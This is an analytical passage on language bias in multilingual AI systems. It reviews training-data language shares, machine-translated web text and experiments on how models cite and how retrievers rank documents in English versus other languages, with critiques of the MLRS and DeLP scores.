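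After all this, developers still choose how much of each language to use. FineWeb2, a popular collection that Hugging Face built from Common Crawl, contains no English at all, so anyone who trains on it has to decide how much English to add. A common rule for setting the proportions is to raise each language's natural share *q* to a power *α* between 0 and 1, then rescale the results so that they add up to 100%:

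*p*ᵢ = *q*ᵢ^*α* / Σⱼ *q*ⱼ^*α*

With *α* = 1, the mix keeps the natural shares, and English outweighs Hindi by about 205 to 1 (41.06% to 0.2%). The ratio falls to about 14 to 1 with *α* = 0.5 and about 5 to 1 with *α* = 0.3. Because the rule adds no new Hindi text, the model trains on the same Hindi pages many more times.

Even without English, FineWeb2 is very uneven. Russian makes up 13.3% of its documents and all African languages together less than 0.5%, according to the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026). Many developers publish sizes in bytes, which can exaggerate the gap between languages because a Hindi character takes three bytes in the standard encoding and a Swahili letter takes one. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025) lists 129.9 billion bytes of Hindi, 93.5 billion of Bengali and 3.3 billion of Swahili. That is 39 times as much Hindi as Swahili in bytes,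 but only about 13 times as much in characters.

### Translated and machine-written text

A web page in Hindi may be a translation of an English page. In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson and colleagues (2024) grouped 6.4 billion web sentences in 90 languages with their translations. Of these sentences, 57.1% were in groups spanning at least three languages. Translation quality was lower in groups with more languages, which suggests that many of those translations were made by machine. Sentences in low-resource languages tended to have more translations.

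The 57.1% is a share of sentences that had at least one match in another language, though people sometimes misquote it as a share of the web. Text that nobody had translated was not in the total. The study is still good evidence that translation is common, especially in languages with little other text.

A machine-translated page adds to the Hindi total, but its facts, examples and choice of subject may all come from an English original. A training mix with 10% Hindi could therefore contain much less than 10% material by Hindi writers. Developers sometimes also add translations deliberately, although the category labelled as translations makes up only 0.06% of MrBERT's mix, or 3.8 billion tokens.

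AI-written text is growing faster in English than in other languages. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimated what proportion of Common Crawl pages contain text that AI wrote or edited. Between January 2025 and August 2026, that proportion grew faster on English-only pages than on pages entirely in other languages, by six percentage points a year. Part of the gap may be measurement error, because the detectors work less well in some languages than in others. If developers filter out these pages, English will probably lose more text than other languages. If they keep them, a growing part of the English share will be the output of earlier models.

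### The amplification ratio

The amplification ratio is a language's share of the training mix divided by its share of the crawl. A ratio above 1 means that the language makes up a larger share of the training mix than of the crawl. The table compares each language's share of MrBERT's training tokens with its share of the March 2026 crawl.

| Language | Share of MrBERT's mix | Share of the crawl | Amplification ratio |
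|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 8.57% | 4.66% | 1.84 |
| English | 67.44% | 41.06% | 1.64 |
| Finnish | 0.27% | 0.37% | 0.73 |
| French | 2.83% | 4.61% | 0.61 |
| German | 2.86% | 5.98% | 0.48 |
| Polish | 0.72% | 2.04% | 0.36 |

English gains, but Spanish gains more, and Finnish fares better than German despite having far less text, so the filtering doesn't seem to simply favor languages with more text. MrBERT's developers probably gave Spanish extra weight on purpose. They left out Hindi, Bengali and Swahili, so the ratio for those languages is zero.

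The ratios are approximate because MrBERT's developers did not train it on the March 2026 crawl alone, and because each ratio is a language's share of tokens divided by its share of pages. A language with longer pages, or one whose words split into more tokens, will look more amplified than it is.

Hindi in Llama 2 is a better test than Finnish of what can happen to a language with a very small share, because Finnish has a fair amount of digital text. Meta listed every language that made up at least 0.005% of the training data, and Hindi was not listed. If Hindi was about 0.2% of the crawl, its ratio was below 0.025, meaning it lost at least 97.5% of its share. *Chitrakshara* gives English a 46% share of Common Crawl, which makes the ratio for English about 1.9. English's share relative to Hindi's was therefore at least 78 times larger in the training data than in the crawl, a far larger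 change than any in the MrBERT table. However, Llama 2 is an old model, and Meta made little attempt to support Hindi in it.

### The material that search systems use

Google and Microsoft do not publish the language shares of their search indexes, so the best public figures are for Wikipedia, which researchers often use as the document collection in retrieval experiments. Of the more than 65 million articles in all language editions, just over 10% are in English and 4.6% are in German. The 53 editions in African languages together have less than 5%, according to the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*. English would therefore make up a much smaller share of the collection for a system that searched every edition than it does of Common Crawl, at least by number of articles.

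However, article counts overstate how much some Wikipedia editions contain. A program wrote most of the roughly six million articles in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, and many are only a few sentences long. English articles are often longer and cover more subjects, so the English edition can supply far more than 10% of the useful passages. Many experiments also search only the English edition, or the English edition and the one in the query's language.

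Retrievers have their own training data, made up of pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer or a title and its article. Training adjusts the lists of numbers a retriever produces until the two texts in a pair have similar lists. BGE-M3, a widely used multilingual retriever from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, was trained on pairs that were 43.9% English and 20.5% Chinese. The other 35.6% covered more than 190 languages, an average of less than 0.2% each.

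English's share of BGE-M3's training mix is only 1.07 times its share of the March 2026 crawl, while Chinese's share is 4.1 times its share of the crawl. If a retriever's training mix determined its preferences, BGE-M3 should favour Chinese as well as English, and a retriever built on MrBERT should favour Spanish. A retriever that favoured English alone would be harder to explain by its training shares.

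## Experiments that show models the same document in different languages

Researchers test directly how a model treats an English document when it has an equally good one in another language, because the make-up of its training text does not show this. They skip the search step, give the model a set of documents and change only the language of one of them. Other experiments supply documents that contradict each other, such as an English article that names one person as a band's singer and a Chinese article that names another, and record which name the model gives.

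A model that reads Swahili badly may miss the right source when the documents agree. But if they conflict over invented facts, no answer is right, so the model's choice shows only which document it relied on.

### A test of citations

The most detailed experiment with agreeing documents is *Linguistic Nepotism*, which Ki and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. They took 270 questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Each question came with an average of three or four short, relevant English documents, which people had collected with Bing. Ki and colleagues used Google Translate to produce versions in Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, French, Korean, Russian, Spanish and Swahili.

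OpenAI's o3 model then wrote a short answer to each question from the English documents, with a numbered citation after each sentence. The researchers kept a sentence only if at least two of three other models picked the same document as its best source and a separate classifier judged that the document supported it. This left 792 sentences. As a check, six people rated how well the cited documents supported a sample of 60 sentences. Sentences that had passed the filters averaged 4.15 out of 5, and those that had failed averaged 2.49.

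The models under test did not write anything of their own. Each received the question, the documents and one of the 792 sentences followed by an opening bracket, and had to predict the document number that came next. The researchers repeated this with the cited document in each of the nine languages, while the question, the sentence and all the other documents stayed in English. Citation accuracy in a language ℓ is the share of the *n* sentences for which the model's most probable next token, *ĉ*ᵢ, is the correct number, *c*ᵢ:

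Acc(ℓ) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ 1[*ĉ*ᵢ = *c*ᵢ]

The citation accuracy gap is the difference from English:

Δ(ℓ) = Acc(ℓ) − Acc(English)

Llama-3.3 70B, a large open model from Meta, cited the correct document 85.9% of the time in English and 67.3% in Swahili. The 18.6-point gap is equivalent to about 147 of the 792 sentences.

### Results with English questions

The table gives the six models' accuracies and the average gap over the eight languages. All six models are open, and the number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

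| Model | English | French | Arabic | Swahili | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 67.4% | 62.9% | 59.5% | 53.0% | −7.7 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 62.6% | 48.4% | 47.6% | 30.4% | −16.5 |
| Aya 23 8B | 60.0% | 48.5% | 43.2% | 22.4% | −19.1 |
| Qwen-3 14B | 83.0% | 76.0% | 72.6% | 54.7% | −12.4 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 86.2% | 79.0% | 78.4% | 74.0% | −8.8 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 85.9% | 77.4% | 67.3% | 67.3% | −14.1 |

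Accuracy was lower than in English for all 48 combinations of model and language, and the difference was statistically significant for 47. The largest drops were in Swahili and Bengali, the two lowest-resource languages. Aya 23 8B does not officially support either, so its sharp drop in Swahili is not very surprising. But both Qwen models officially support Swahili and still lost 32 and 28 points. Size alone does not remove the problem, since Llama-3.3 70B lost more than the much smaller Gemma-3 27B.

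The position of the document also matters. Language models tend to make less use of material in the middle of a long input, and the gap between English and the other languages was widest there for every model. A Swahili document placed third out of five is therefore at a disadvantage because of both its position and its language.

In some errors, the model produced no citation at all. When Ki and colleagues allowed only valid document numbers as output, Aya 23 8B's accuracy rose from 22.4% to 47.2% for Swahili and from 60.0% to 81.7% for English, so the gap between the two languages hardly changed. For Qwen-3 8B, it shrank from 32 points to 19. Llama-3.3 70B did far worse under this restriction, scoring only 51.0% in English, and the reason remains unclear.

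A model could take its facts from one document and cite another. To check for this, the researchers used ContextCite, which removes sentences from the documents and estimates how much each sentence influenced the model's output. The cited document had more influence when it was in English, so its language affected the model's output as well as its choice of citation.

The researchers also read off each model's best guess at successive layers, the stages through which it processes text. Llama-3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, produced no valid document number before about layer 18, mostly settled on one by layer 22, and rarely corrected a wrong choice after that. There was no sign that it first favoured an English document and then switched.

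### Poor reading or a preference for English

A model that cites a Swahili document less often may favour the English documents around it, or it may have trouble matching an English sentence to Swahili text. In a control experiment that helps separate these explanations, Ki and colleagues put all the documents in the same foreign language, leaving only the question and the sentence in English. Accuracy improved in 47 of the 48 combinations but mostly stayed well below the English level. For Llama-3.3 70B, the gap between English and Swahili fell from 18.6 points to 9.6.

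Averaged over all models and languages, the gap was 13.1 points when the other documents were in English and 9.0 points when they were not. The 9.0-point gap looks more like difficulty in reading or matching than a preference for English, because the models had no English document to prefer, although Ki and colleagues take it as evidence that the preference persists. If it does reflect such difficulty, competition from English documents accounts for only about a third of the 13.1-point gap. This estimate is rough, because telling several Swahili documents apart may be harder than recognising the only Swahili one.

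Either way, the model cites a Swahili publisher's article less often than it should, but the remedy may be different. Better training in Swahili should reduce the reading errors, while an instruction to treat all languages equally probably would not.

### Questions in other languages

To separate English preference from same-language preference, Ki and colleagues translated the questions into the eight other languages and had o3 write new answers from the translated documents. They then tested four arrangements, with the cited document in English or the query language and the remaining documents in English or the query language.

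For most of the models, the advantage of English disappeared when the query was in another language. In 28 of the 48 combinations of model and language, accuracy was highest when the cited document was in the query language and the other documents were in English. In another seven, it was highest when all the documents were in the query language. It was highest with an English cited document in only 13 combinations, six of which were for Llama-3.3 70B.

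Picking the best of four scores can exaggerate small differences, so it is better to compare arrangements that differ only in the language of the cited document. When the other documents were in English, the models cited the query-language version more accurately than the English one in 38 of the 48 combinations, and its average lead across all 48 was 3.0 points. When the other documents were in the query language, the models did so in 30 combinations, and the average lead was 1.5 points.

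These figures give a rough estimate of how much of the headline gap is same-language preference. As before, let *a* be the bonus for a document in English and *b* the bonus for one in the language of the question, now measured in points of citation accuracy. The English questions give *a + b* = 13.1, and the other questions, with English surroundings, give *b − a* = 3.0, so *b* is about 8.1 points and *a* about 5.0.

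| Model | *a + b* | *b − a* | Same-language bonus *b* | English bonus *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 7.7 | 4.9 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 16.5 | 1.4 | 8.9 | 7.6 |
| Aya 23 8B | 19.1 | 6.7 | 12.9 | 6.2 |
| Qwen-3 14B | 12.4 | 1.6 | 7.0 | 5.4 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 8.8 | 3.4 | 6.1 | 2.7 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 14.1 | 0.2 | 7.2 | 6.9 |
| Average | 13.1 | 3.0 | 8.1 | 5.0 |

On this estimate, about three fifths of the apparent English preference is a same-language preference. The English bonus is smaller but positive for every model, and it includes any advantage a model gets from reading English better than other languages.

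The calculation assumes that percentages can simply be added, and the two experiments used different sentences. The test probably also inflates *b*, because a model can find the right document partly by matching words. The sentence that needs a source is always in the language of the question, and o3 wrote it from documents in that language. Ki and colleagues found no significant difference between the English documents and their translations in how similar they were to the English questions, but they didn't compare the documents with the sentences that needed a source.

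Scholars similarly tend to cite work in the language in which they write, according to studies by Yitzhaki (1998) and by Egghe and colleagues (1999) that Ki and colleagues cite. Some of those scholars presumably couldn't read work in other languages. Multilingual models usually can, at least to some extent, so that explanation applies less to them.

### Irrelevant English documents

Real search results include pages that don't answer the question. In a further test, Ki and colleagues gave each model 231 English questions about Wikipedia articles, each with one relevant document and one that human annotators had judged irrelevant, usually on a related subject. When asked for the length of the Omo River in Ethiopia, a model cited an English document about the river's tributaries instead of the relevant document, shown in Korean, which gave the length as 760 km.

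Translating the relevant document reduced accuracy in 41 of the 48 combinations. Ki and colleagues conclude that models often cite irrelevant English documents over relevant foreign ones, but the stronger models rarely did. Llama-3.3 70B was right 97.4% of the time when both documents were in English and 92.6% when the relevant one was in Spanish, its worst result. That is 11 more errors in 231 questions. Aya 23 8B made 39 more errors when the relevant document was in Swahili.

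Translating the irrelevant document instead improved accuracy in 47 combinations, so irrelevant documents misled the models less in other languages than in English. When the questions were in other languages, accuracy was generally lowest with the relevant document in English and the irrelevant one in the language of the question. A Korean speaker could therefore get an irrelevant Korean source instead of a relevant English one.

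### The effect of translation

In the main experiment, every English document was an original and every foreign document was a machine translation, so Ki and colleagues checked in several ways whether poor translation could explain the gap.

The translations' scores from an automatic quality-estimation program had almost no correlation with whether a model cited the document correctly. Bengali translations also scored higher than Arabic ones, yet the average gap was larger for Bengali (18.0 points, versus 12.8 for Arabic).

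Ki and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a different translation system, TowerInstruct, and accuracy was again highest in English. But TowerInstruct was much worse at Arabic, where the quality score fell from 0.511 to 0.311, and Arabic now had the largest gap for every model. They attributed that gap to the poor translations. Translation quality evidently matters when it is bad enough, even if it doesn't explain the differences between Google's translations.

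The most informative check reversed the direction of translation. For 100 questions in each of the eight languages, the researchers took documents that people had written in that language and translated them into English. The query-language original beat the English translation in all 48 combinations, by an average of 10.8 points. In the same arrangement, the lead had been only 1.5 points when the query-language documents were translations. The two tests used different questions, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the larger lead is what we would expect if models cite originals more readily than translations. If they do, part of the 5.0-point English bonus comes from the English documents being originals.

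Translation cannot explain everything, however, because Llama-3.3 70B used English texts better even when they were the translations. In a test closer to real use, the model wrote reports in answer to English questions, using documents originally written in Chinese, Persian and Russian. When the researchers translated all the documents into English, the citations fully supported 34% of the sentences that needed a citation. The figure was 28% when they left the Chinese documents in the original and translated the rest, 23% when they left only the Russian documents in the original, and 13% when they left only the Persian ones.

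### Two experiments from 2024

Earlier studies had found both kinds of preference by using documents that disagreed. In *Faux Polyglot*, Sharma, Murray and Xiao (2024) invented a festival on a fictional planet and a war between two fictional regions, so that no model could know the facts from training. They made two partly contradictory versions of each story, for a total of 170 documents in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Arabic, mostly through machine translation. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, received both versions, either in the same language or in two different ones.

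The answers drew on the document in the query language 42% of the time and on the foreign one 29.6% of the time. Another 8.6% combined the two, and the rest matched neither. On questions where the documents contradicted each other, the models used the query-language version 35% of the time and the foreign one 12%. On questions where only one document contained the fact, the shares were almost equal, at 41% and 40%, so a foreign source was at little disadvantage.

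Sharma and colleagues also examined cases in which neither document was in the language of the question, a comparison missing from *Linguistic Nepotism*. Same-language preference could not affect these results. The models used English documents 49.3% of the time, followed by German (44.5%), Chinese (42.1%), Hindi (40.8%) and Arabic (39.8%), a gap of less than ten points between first and last.

Another experiment tested moonshot-v1-8k, a model tailored for Chinese, with English and Chinese documents. For questions in German, Arabic and Hindi, it used the English document more often than the Chinese one, by 19 to 29 percentage points. Even for questions in Chinese, it used the English document slightly more often (44.1% to 41.6%). Tailoring a model for a language evidently does not guarantee that it will favour documents in that language.

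The retrieval results were less favourable to English. Sharma and colleagues had eight commercial retrieval models rank the invented documents, and on average 68% of the top ten were in the query language. Chance would give 20% if the five languages had equal numbers of documents. The next most favoured language depended on the retriever and could change from one version to the next. OpenAI's ada-002 ranked Arabic next for German, Chinese and Hindi questions, while its successor, embedding-3, ranked English next. Voyage's voyage-2 ranked Arabic next for questions in all four other languages, but a version trained to follow instructions ranked English next for German and Chinese questions.

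Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Languages are Equal*, found a stronger advantage for English. They took 197 Wikipedia documents that existed in eight languages, changed the dates to fall between 2124 and 2200, and replaced the names with invented ones. Three experts per language checked the edited documents. To test preference, they gave a model eight documents in random order, one in each language, each with a different answer to the same question.

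Answers from the English document were the most common overall for nearly all the models, usually followed by those from the French, Spanish and Portuguese documents. The document in the language of the question also had an advantage, which for GPT-4o could exceed that of English. When the question was in Portuguese, GPT-4o's replies contained 48.1% of the three-character sequences in the Portuguese document's answer and 35.8% of those in the English document's answer.

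Wu and colleagues then tested how many non-English documents it took to outweigh an English one, giving the non-English documents the same answer and the English document a different one. Alibaba's Qwen2-7B followed the English document about as often as the others when there were three others, and GPT-3.5-Turbo did so when there were four. When the questions were in English, both models used the English answer most if its document came first, and relied more on the other languages if it came later. A search system that usually puts English results at the top would therefore strengthen any preference for English the generator already has.

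### Newer models

Two studies from 2026 repeated this kind of test on newer models and came to different conclusions about English. Östling and Kurfalı (2026), in *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, hid two contradictory sentences in a collection of up to 34 news articles. One sentence might name John Delcroft as the singer of an invented band, and the other John Ashwren. They then swapped the languages of the two sentences and the articles around them, and asked again. If a model gives the name from the Chinese sentence both times, for example, it is following the language. If it gives the same name both times, something else determined its answer, such as the position of the sentence or the name itself.

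One study tested 12 models with text and questions in English, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. Taken together, the models showed no general preference for English in the longest collections of articles, which had about 25,000 words. Chinese did best there, and every other language clearly beat Russian, although the models could find facts in Russian text when all the articles were in Russian. In short collections of about 1,000 words, however, English beat German and Turkish.

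Two of OpenAI's models strongly preferred English, though the averages don't show it. Each model was tested on 480 comparisons between English and another language. In the long collections, GPT-5.2 followed the English sentence both times in 273 comparisons and the other language both times in 29. For GPT-5-mini, the counts were 221 and 36. The preference held whatever the language of the question. When the questions were in Chinese, German, Russian or Turkish, GPT-5.2 chose English in 87% to 90% of the comparisons in which it followed the same language both times. The smaller GPT-5-nano favored the other language, following it both times in 133 comparisons and English in 54.

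Östling and Kurfalı write that language decided at most about 10% of cases, but this appears to be a mistake. They divide the count for one pair of languages by 1,200, the number of comparisons for all ten pairs together, but each pair has only 120. GPT-5-mini's choice between English and Russian followed the language in 97 of those 120, or 81%.

The models almost never mentioned that the articles disagreed, partly because they were instructed to answer with only a name. Without that instruction, GPT-5.2 gave both names in 37% of the short collections, up from none. The researchers also kept the models' step-by-step reasoning to a minimum, so models might detect more of the conflicts with more reasoning.

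In *Where's Waldo?* (October 2026), Ki, Zhang and colleagues found that models strongly preferred sources in the language of the question and showed little sign of preferring English ones. The study has the same lead author as *Linguistic Nepotism* but uses real Wikipedia articles. The researchers looked for facts that editors had added to the French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali version of an article but that the English version lacked. They gave each model both articles and asked about the fact in both languages. To make sure the answer came from the articles, they used only facts more recent than the model's training data and dropped any question the model could answer without the articles.

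The five commercial models, which included GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.3, did about equally well in either language. If only the Hindi report of the Kanpur crash gave the hour, and the search retrieved that report, a model like these could probably find the hour for someone who asked in English. The three open models were much smaller, and their accuracy was 12 to 18 points lower when the question was in English.

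The researchers then inserted a contradictory version of the fact into the English article, and all eight models began to favor the article written in the language of the question. On average, their answers agreed with the non-English article 55.7 percentage points more often when the question was in that article's language than when it was in English.

The English article did not have a comparable influence on the answers. In a version with the roles reversed, GPT-5.5 gave the English article's fact 76.5% of the time when asked in English but only 20.4% when asked in the other language. The other seven models showed the same pattern. People who ask in Korean and people who ask in English can therefore get different facts from the same two articles, and may not learn that the articles disagree.

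This is hard to reconcile with GPT-5.2's preference for English in the news articles. Text length probably does not explain the difference, because GPT-5.2 favoured English just as strongly in the short collections (255 comparisons to 29). A more plausible explanation is that Östling and Kurfalı translated all their foreign text from English and used English-sounding surnames, so the English sentence may have seemed more natural. *Where's Waldo?* paired articles that people had written in each language, although a model wrote the inserted conflicts. OpenAI may also have changed something between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. Testing both models on both sets of documents would help to distinguish between these explanations.

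### What artificial document sets cannot show

The retrieval results in *Faux Polyglot* suggest that in a real search, many foreign-language documents would never reach the generator. A model that treats languages very unequally in experiments could therefore seldom do so in practice, while one that treats them equally could still cite almost only English sources.

Invented facts also remove the influence of what a model learned in training. Sharma and colleagues intended this, so that the answers would come from the documents. In ordinary use, however, a model's training data often already covers the subject, perhaps mostly in English, and the model may favor a document that agrees with that data. Even *Where's Waldo?* leaves out this effect, since it keeps only questions that the model cannot answer without the documents. Its two tests for this excluded about three quarters of the questions.

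The documents are also more alike than real documents in different languages. A translated English article keeps the English writer's choice of facts and point of view, while a Korean newspaper might cover the same event with different witnesses and local detail. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they varied only the language, not the culture behind it. Their results come from two invented stories, and Östling and Kurfalı's come from four pairs of sentence templates, so a quirk in one story or template pair could affect many comparisons at once.

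These experiments also cannot show how large the effect of a language preference is compared with the effect of how many sources are available in each language. Park and colleagues argue that availability explains much of the apparent preference for English. Checking that claim requires tests on real collections of documents.

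## Benchmarks of search and ranking: preference or availability

Researchers test the search step with benchmarks that pair questions with a large collection of passages and mark the passages that answer each question. Park and Lee concluded from one of these benchmarks that the retriever BGE-M3 favours English, often even over the language of the question. In January 2026, Park, Lee and two colleagues argued that this was mostly due to the availability of English passages.

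### The rank-shift score

Park and Lee used 2,827 questions from MKQA, a set of English Google queries that translators later put into 25 languages. The retriever ranked passages from Wikipedia. To see which languages it favours, they measured how far passages rise in the ranking after translation into a given language, a score they called MultiLingualRankShift (MLRS).

BGE-M3 first ranks passages in several languages for a question. A translation program then puts the passages into the target language, and an encoder ranks them again for the same question. If a passage moves from rank *r* to rank *r′*, its gain is *r* − *r′*, or zero if it fell. The most it could have gained is *r* − 1. The score for a question is the total gain as a percentage of the total possible gain:

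MLRS = 100 × Σ max(*r* − *r′*, 0) / Σ (*r* − 1)

Suppose three passages at ranks 2, 3 and 5 move to ranks 1, 4 and 2. They gain 1, 0 and 3 places out of a possible 1, 2 and 4, so the score is 4/7, or 57. A high score for English means that passages rise far in the ranking when they are in English.

Averaged over three encoders, English scored 44.4 for Korean questions and Korean scored 42.2. English also scored 4 to 7.5 points higher than the language of the question for French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese, and about the same for Chinese and Japanese. Park and Lee suggested that the encoders represent English best because their training data contained so much of it.

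MLRS counts passages that rise and ignores those that fall, so even putting 50 passages in random order would produce a score of about 34. Korean scored 33.9 for English questions, so translating passages into Korean helped them no more than shuffling them would have.

The result also depends on the translation program. If it writes clumsy Korean, passages translated into Korean will climb less in the ranking even if the retriever has no language preference. Park and Lee used a small translation model for the main experiment and repeated part of it with GPT-4o-mini on 100 questions. With the better translations, Korean scored higher than English for Korean questions (47.2 to 42.6), but English still led for French questions (50.8 to 47.4) and Spanish ones (50.7 to 46.0). English's lead over Korean may therefore have come from the translator, but its lead over French and Spanish needs another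 explanation.

### Where the benchmark's answers are

Park and colleagues tested that explanation by checking which Wikipedias contained the gold passages. Their version of the benchmark has 2,827 questions, each in 13 languages, for a total of 36,751 question-language pairs. The gold passage was in English Wikipedia for 73.3% of these pairs, in Japanese Wikipedia for 1.4%, in German for 1.2%, and in Korean, Chinese, Arabic and Thai for less than 1% each. A retriever that returns English passages for a Korean question may do so simply because the answer is in English Wikipedia.

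But these percentages exaggerate the imbalance. The benchmark's makers marked the gold passages in English Wikipedia, and Park and colleagues then checked whether the other editions had a linked version of the same article. A Korean article that answers the question does not count if it has a different subject or lacks the link. Park and colleagues acknowledge that a figure of 1% does not mean 99% of the questions cannot be answered from that edition.

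None of the published counts is a multiple of 13, though each should be, because all 13 translations of a question share the same gold pages. The marked answers are probably overwhelmingly in English, but the counts don't establish that English has 50 or 100 times as much useful evidence as German or Korean.

### A correction for availability

To remove the effect of availability from MLRS, Park and colleagues developed a second score, Debiased Language Preference, or DeLP. They fitted a regression, a formula that predicts each MLRS score from other quantities. It uses six:

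- exposure, the language's share of the 50 passages that the retriever returns
- the number of passages in that language's Wikipedia
- the typical length of those passages
- the share of questions with a gold passage in that language
- the share of questions about places or cultures where people speak the language, as judged by GPT-4o-mini
- whether the passage and the question are in the same language

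DeLP is the part of the score that the regression fails to predict, plus the overall average, which keeps the numbers on a similar scale:

DeLP = MLRS − predicted MLRS + average MLRS

The table shows results for Korean questions. The first column of figures is each language's share of the 131.6 million Wikipedia passages in the collection, and the second is its share of the 50 passages retrieved. The shares do not add up to 100% because the table leaves out five languages.

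| Language of passages | Share of collection | Share of top 50 | MLRS | DeLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 19.0% | 23.1% | 44.4 | 37.7 |
| Korean | 1.2% | 17.4% | 42.2 | 43.4 |
| Japanese | 20.5% | 10.4% | 38.2 | 43.6 |
| French | 9.9% | 7.9% | 36.8 | 34.9 |
| Spanish | 7.6% | 6.9% | 36.2 | 34.8 |
| Italian | 6.2% | 6.2% | 36.0 | 34.7 |
| Portuguese | 3.6% | 5.1% | 35.7 | 35.7 |
| Chinese | 8.4% | 4.8% | 35.4 | 41.8 |

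English leads Korean by 2.2 points before the correction and trails it by 5.7 points afterwards. Park and colleagues conclude that the English preference in earlier studies was largely due to which languages the evidence was in, and that retrievers actually favour passages in the language of the question.

The first two columns support this conclusion without any regression. Korean passages are 14 times as common in the results as in the collection, compared with 1.4 times for Portuguese and 1.2 times for English. If the retriever had no preference and relevant passages were distributed across languages like all passages, Korean would make up about 1% of the results. Relevant passages are probably not distributed that way, especially for questions about Korea, but a 14-fold difference is hard to explain without a strong same-language preference.

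### Problems with the correction

Some of the corrected scores do not fit the conclusion. English still scores higher than the language of the question for questions in French (41.2 to 40.1), Italian (40.6 to 39.1) and Spanish (40.7 to 38.2).

For Portuguese questions, English passages score lower than Portuguese ones, 40.6 to 46.1, but that result looks suspicious. The correction adds 6.3 points to the score of Portuguese passages for Portuguese questions, but changes it by less than 0.1 points for questions in every other language. No other language shows a similar jump. If Portuguese followed the same pattern as French, Italian and Spanish, English passages would also lead for Portuguese questions.

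Some of the other scores are implausible. For Italian questions, Chinese passages score higher than Italian ones, 40.6 to 39.1, even though only 1.6% of the retrieved passages were in Chinese. For Korean questions, Japanese passages score slightly higher than Korean ones. Park and colleagues see this as a sign that retrievers favour related languages, which could explain the result for Korean and Japanese but not for Italian and Chinese.

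A more basic problem is that exposure comes from the retriever's own results. If a retriever favours English, English takes up more of the top 50, and the regression then corrects for that larger share. This is like testing whether an employer favours men after adjusting for how many men it hired. Exposure and MLRS have a correlation of 0.99, and in the table above they put the eight languages in the same order. Removing everything that exposure predicts may therefore remove the preference along with the availability effect.

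The correction also takes almost exactly 6.7 points from English whatever the language of the question. Exposure should have made this deduction vary, because English made up 23% of the results for Korean questions and 30% for French ones. In practice, the correction is a fixed adjustment for each language. Four of the six quantities depend only on the language of the passage, and the regression covers only eight languages. With so few languages, it can attribute almost any difference between them to these quantities, even one that reflects a real preference. English is also the only language with a large share of the gold passages, so the data cannot show how a retriever would treat another language with as large a share.

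Park and colleagues tested the correction by changing the gold passages in steps from all Korean to all English while keeping the retriever the same. A score unaffected by the language of the gold passages would have stayed nearly constant. MLRS varied over a range of 10.4 points and DeLP, the corrected score, over 9.6, so the correction removed only about 8% of the variation it was meant to remove.

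Park and colleagues are right that MLRS cannot separate preference from availability, but DeLP does not do so reliably either. The evidence for a same-language preference is strong. It is unclear how much preference for English remains, and the amount may differ between question languages.

### What rerankers do with the candidates

In a study published in April 2026, Wang and colleagues used the same questions and retriever but reached almost the opposite conclusion about availability. For each question, BGE-M3 fetched 50 candidate passages from Wikipedia in 13 languages, and a reranker then selected the best five. They wanted to know whether the reranker left out useful candidates because of their language.

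Most of the five chosen passages were in English or the language of the question. For the same reranker, Wang and colleagues report a combined share of around 60% in their results but more than 70% in their introduction, and the reason for the difference is unclear. In Park and colleagues' retrieval results for the same 13 languages, English and the question's language together averaged about 45% of the top 50. If the two sets of candidates were similar, the reranker raised the share by at least 15 points.

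The passages in those languages could have been better, so Wang and colleagues estimated how well a system could do if it always chose the best language for each question. A generator answered each question separately from each language's five best candidate passages, and the researchers kept the highest score. The score is the percentage of three-character sequences in the correct answer that also appear in the generated one.

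| Generator | BGE reranker | Qwen3 reranker | Best language for each question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 48.9 | 47.1 | 63.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46.7 | 44.9 | 61.3 |

The best case beats the ordinary system by about 15 points with the BGE reranker and 16 with Qwen3. The best answers came from a variety of languages, and the question's own language did not dominate. Wang and colleagues conclude that good evidence is available in many languages and that biased rerankers hide it.

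But the ordinary system gets one attempt at each question, while the best case gets up to 13. Some of the extra attempts will succeed by luck, especially when the model has partly learned the answer in training. Reading the score of 48.9 as the percentage of questions answered correctly leaves 51.1% wrong. If 12 further attempts at those questions each had a 3% chance of success, at least one would succeed on 31% of them (1 − 0.97¹²). That would raise the score by about 16 points, which is more than the gap for the BGE reranker.

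Luck probably contributes less than this, because the attempts are not independent and many questions lack candidates in some of the 13 languages. A fair control would be to divide the same 50 candidates into random groups of mixed languages, answer from each group and again keep the highest score. Only the difference between that score and the best case would measure the value of choosing the right language. Without this control, the 15-point gap is an upper limit on the harm from language bias.

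The example that Wang and colleagues use to illustrate the bias also has another explanation. The question is who plays the blue lady in the film *The Fifth Element*. A German passage names the right actress, Maïwenn, but the reranker placed it tenth, and the model answered Milla Jovovich. The top five passages, in Spanish, English, Italian, Russian and Chinese, were all general descriptions of the film, so the German passage may have ranked low because of its content rather than its language.

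### Why the two studies disagree about the evidence

The two studies define good evidence differently. Suppose passages in English, French, German and Korean all answer a question equally well. Park and colleagues start from the page marked in English Wikipedia, so English counts as having the evidence, and the other languages count only if they have a linked version of that page. Wang and colleagues look at which passages lead to the best answer and divide the credit equally between languages that tie, so each of the four gets a quarter. As a result, evidence looks more concentrated in English under the first method than under the second.

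The second method can also credit passages that contributed nothing. If a generator learned the answer in training, it may answer correctly whatever passages it receives, and every language then gets an equal share of the credit. Park and colleagues found that such knowledge matters a great deal. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 30.7 on the Chinese questions without documents and 30.9 with them. For Qwen3-235B, a large open model, documents raised the score on Korean questions from 27.5 to 42.3, so knowledge from training does not fully explain its score.

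Distinguishing preference from availability would require people to judge whether passages in every language answer the question. Researchers could instead build a collection that they know contains the same amount of evidence in every language.

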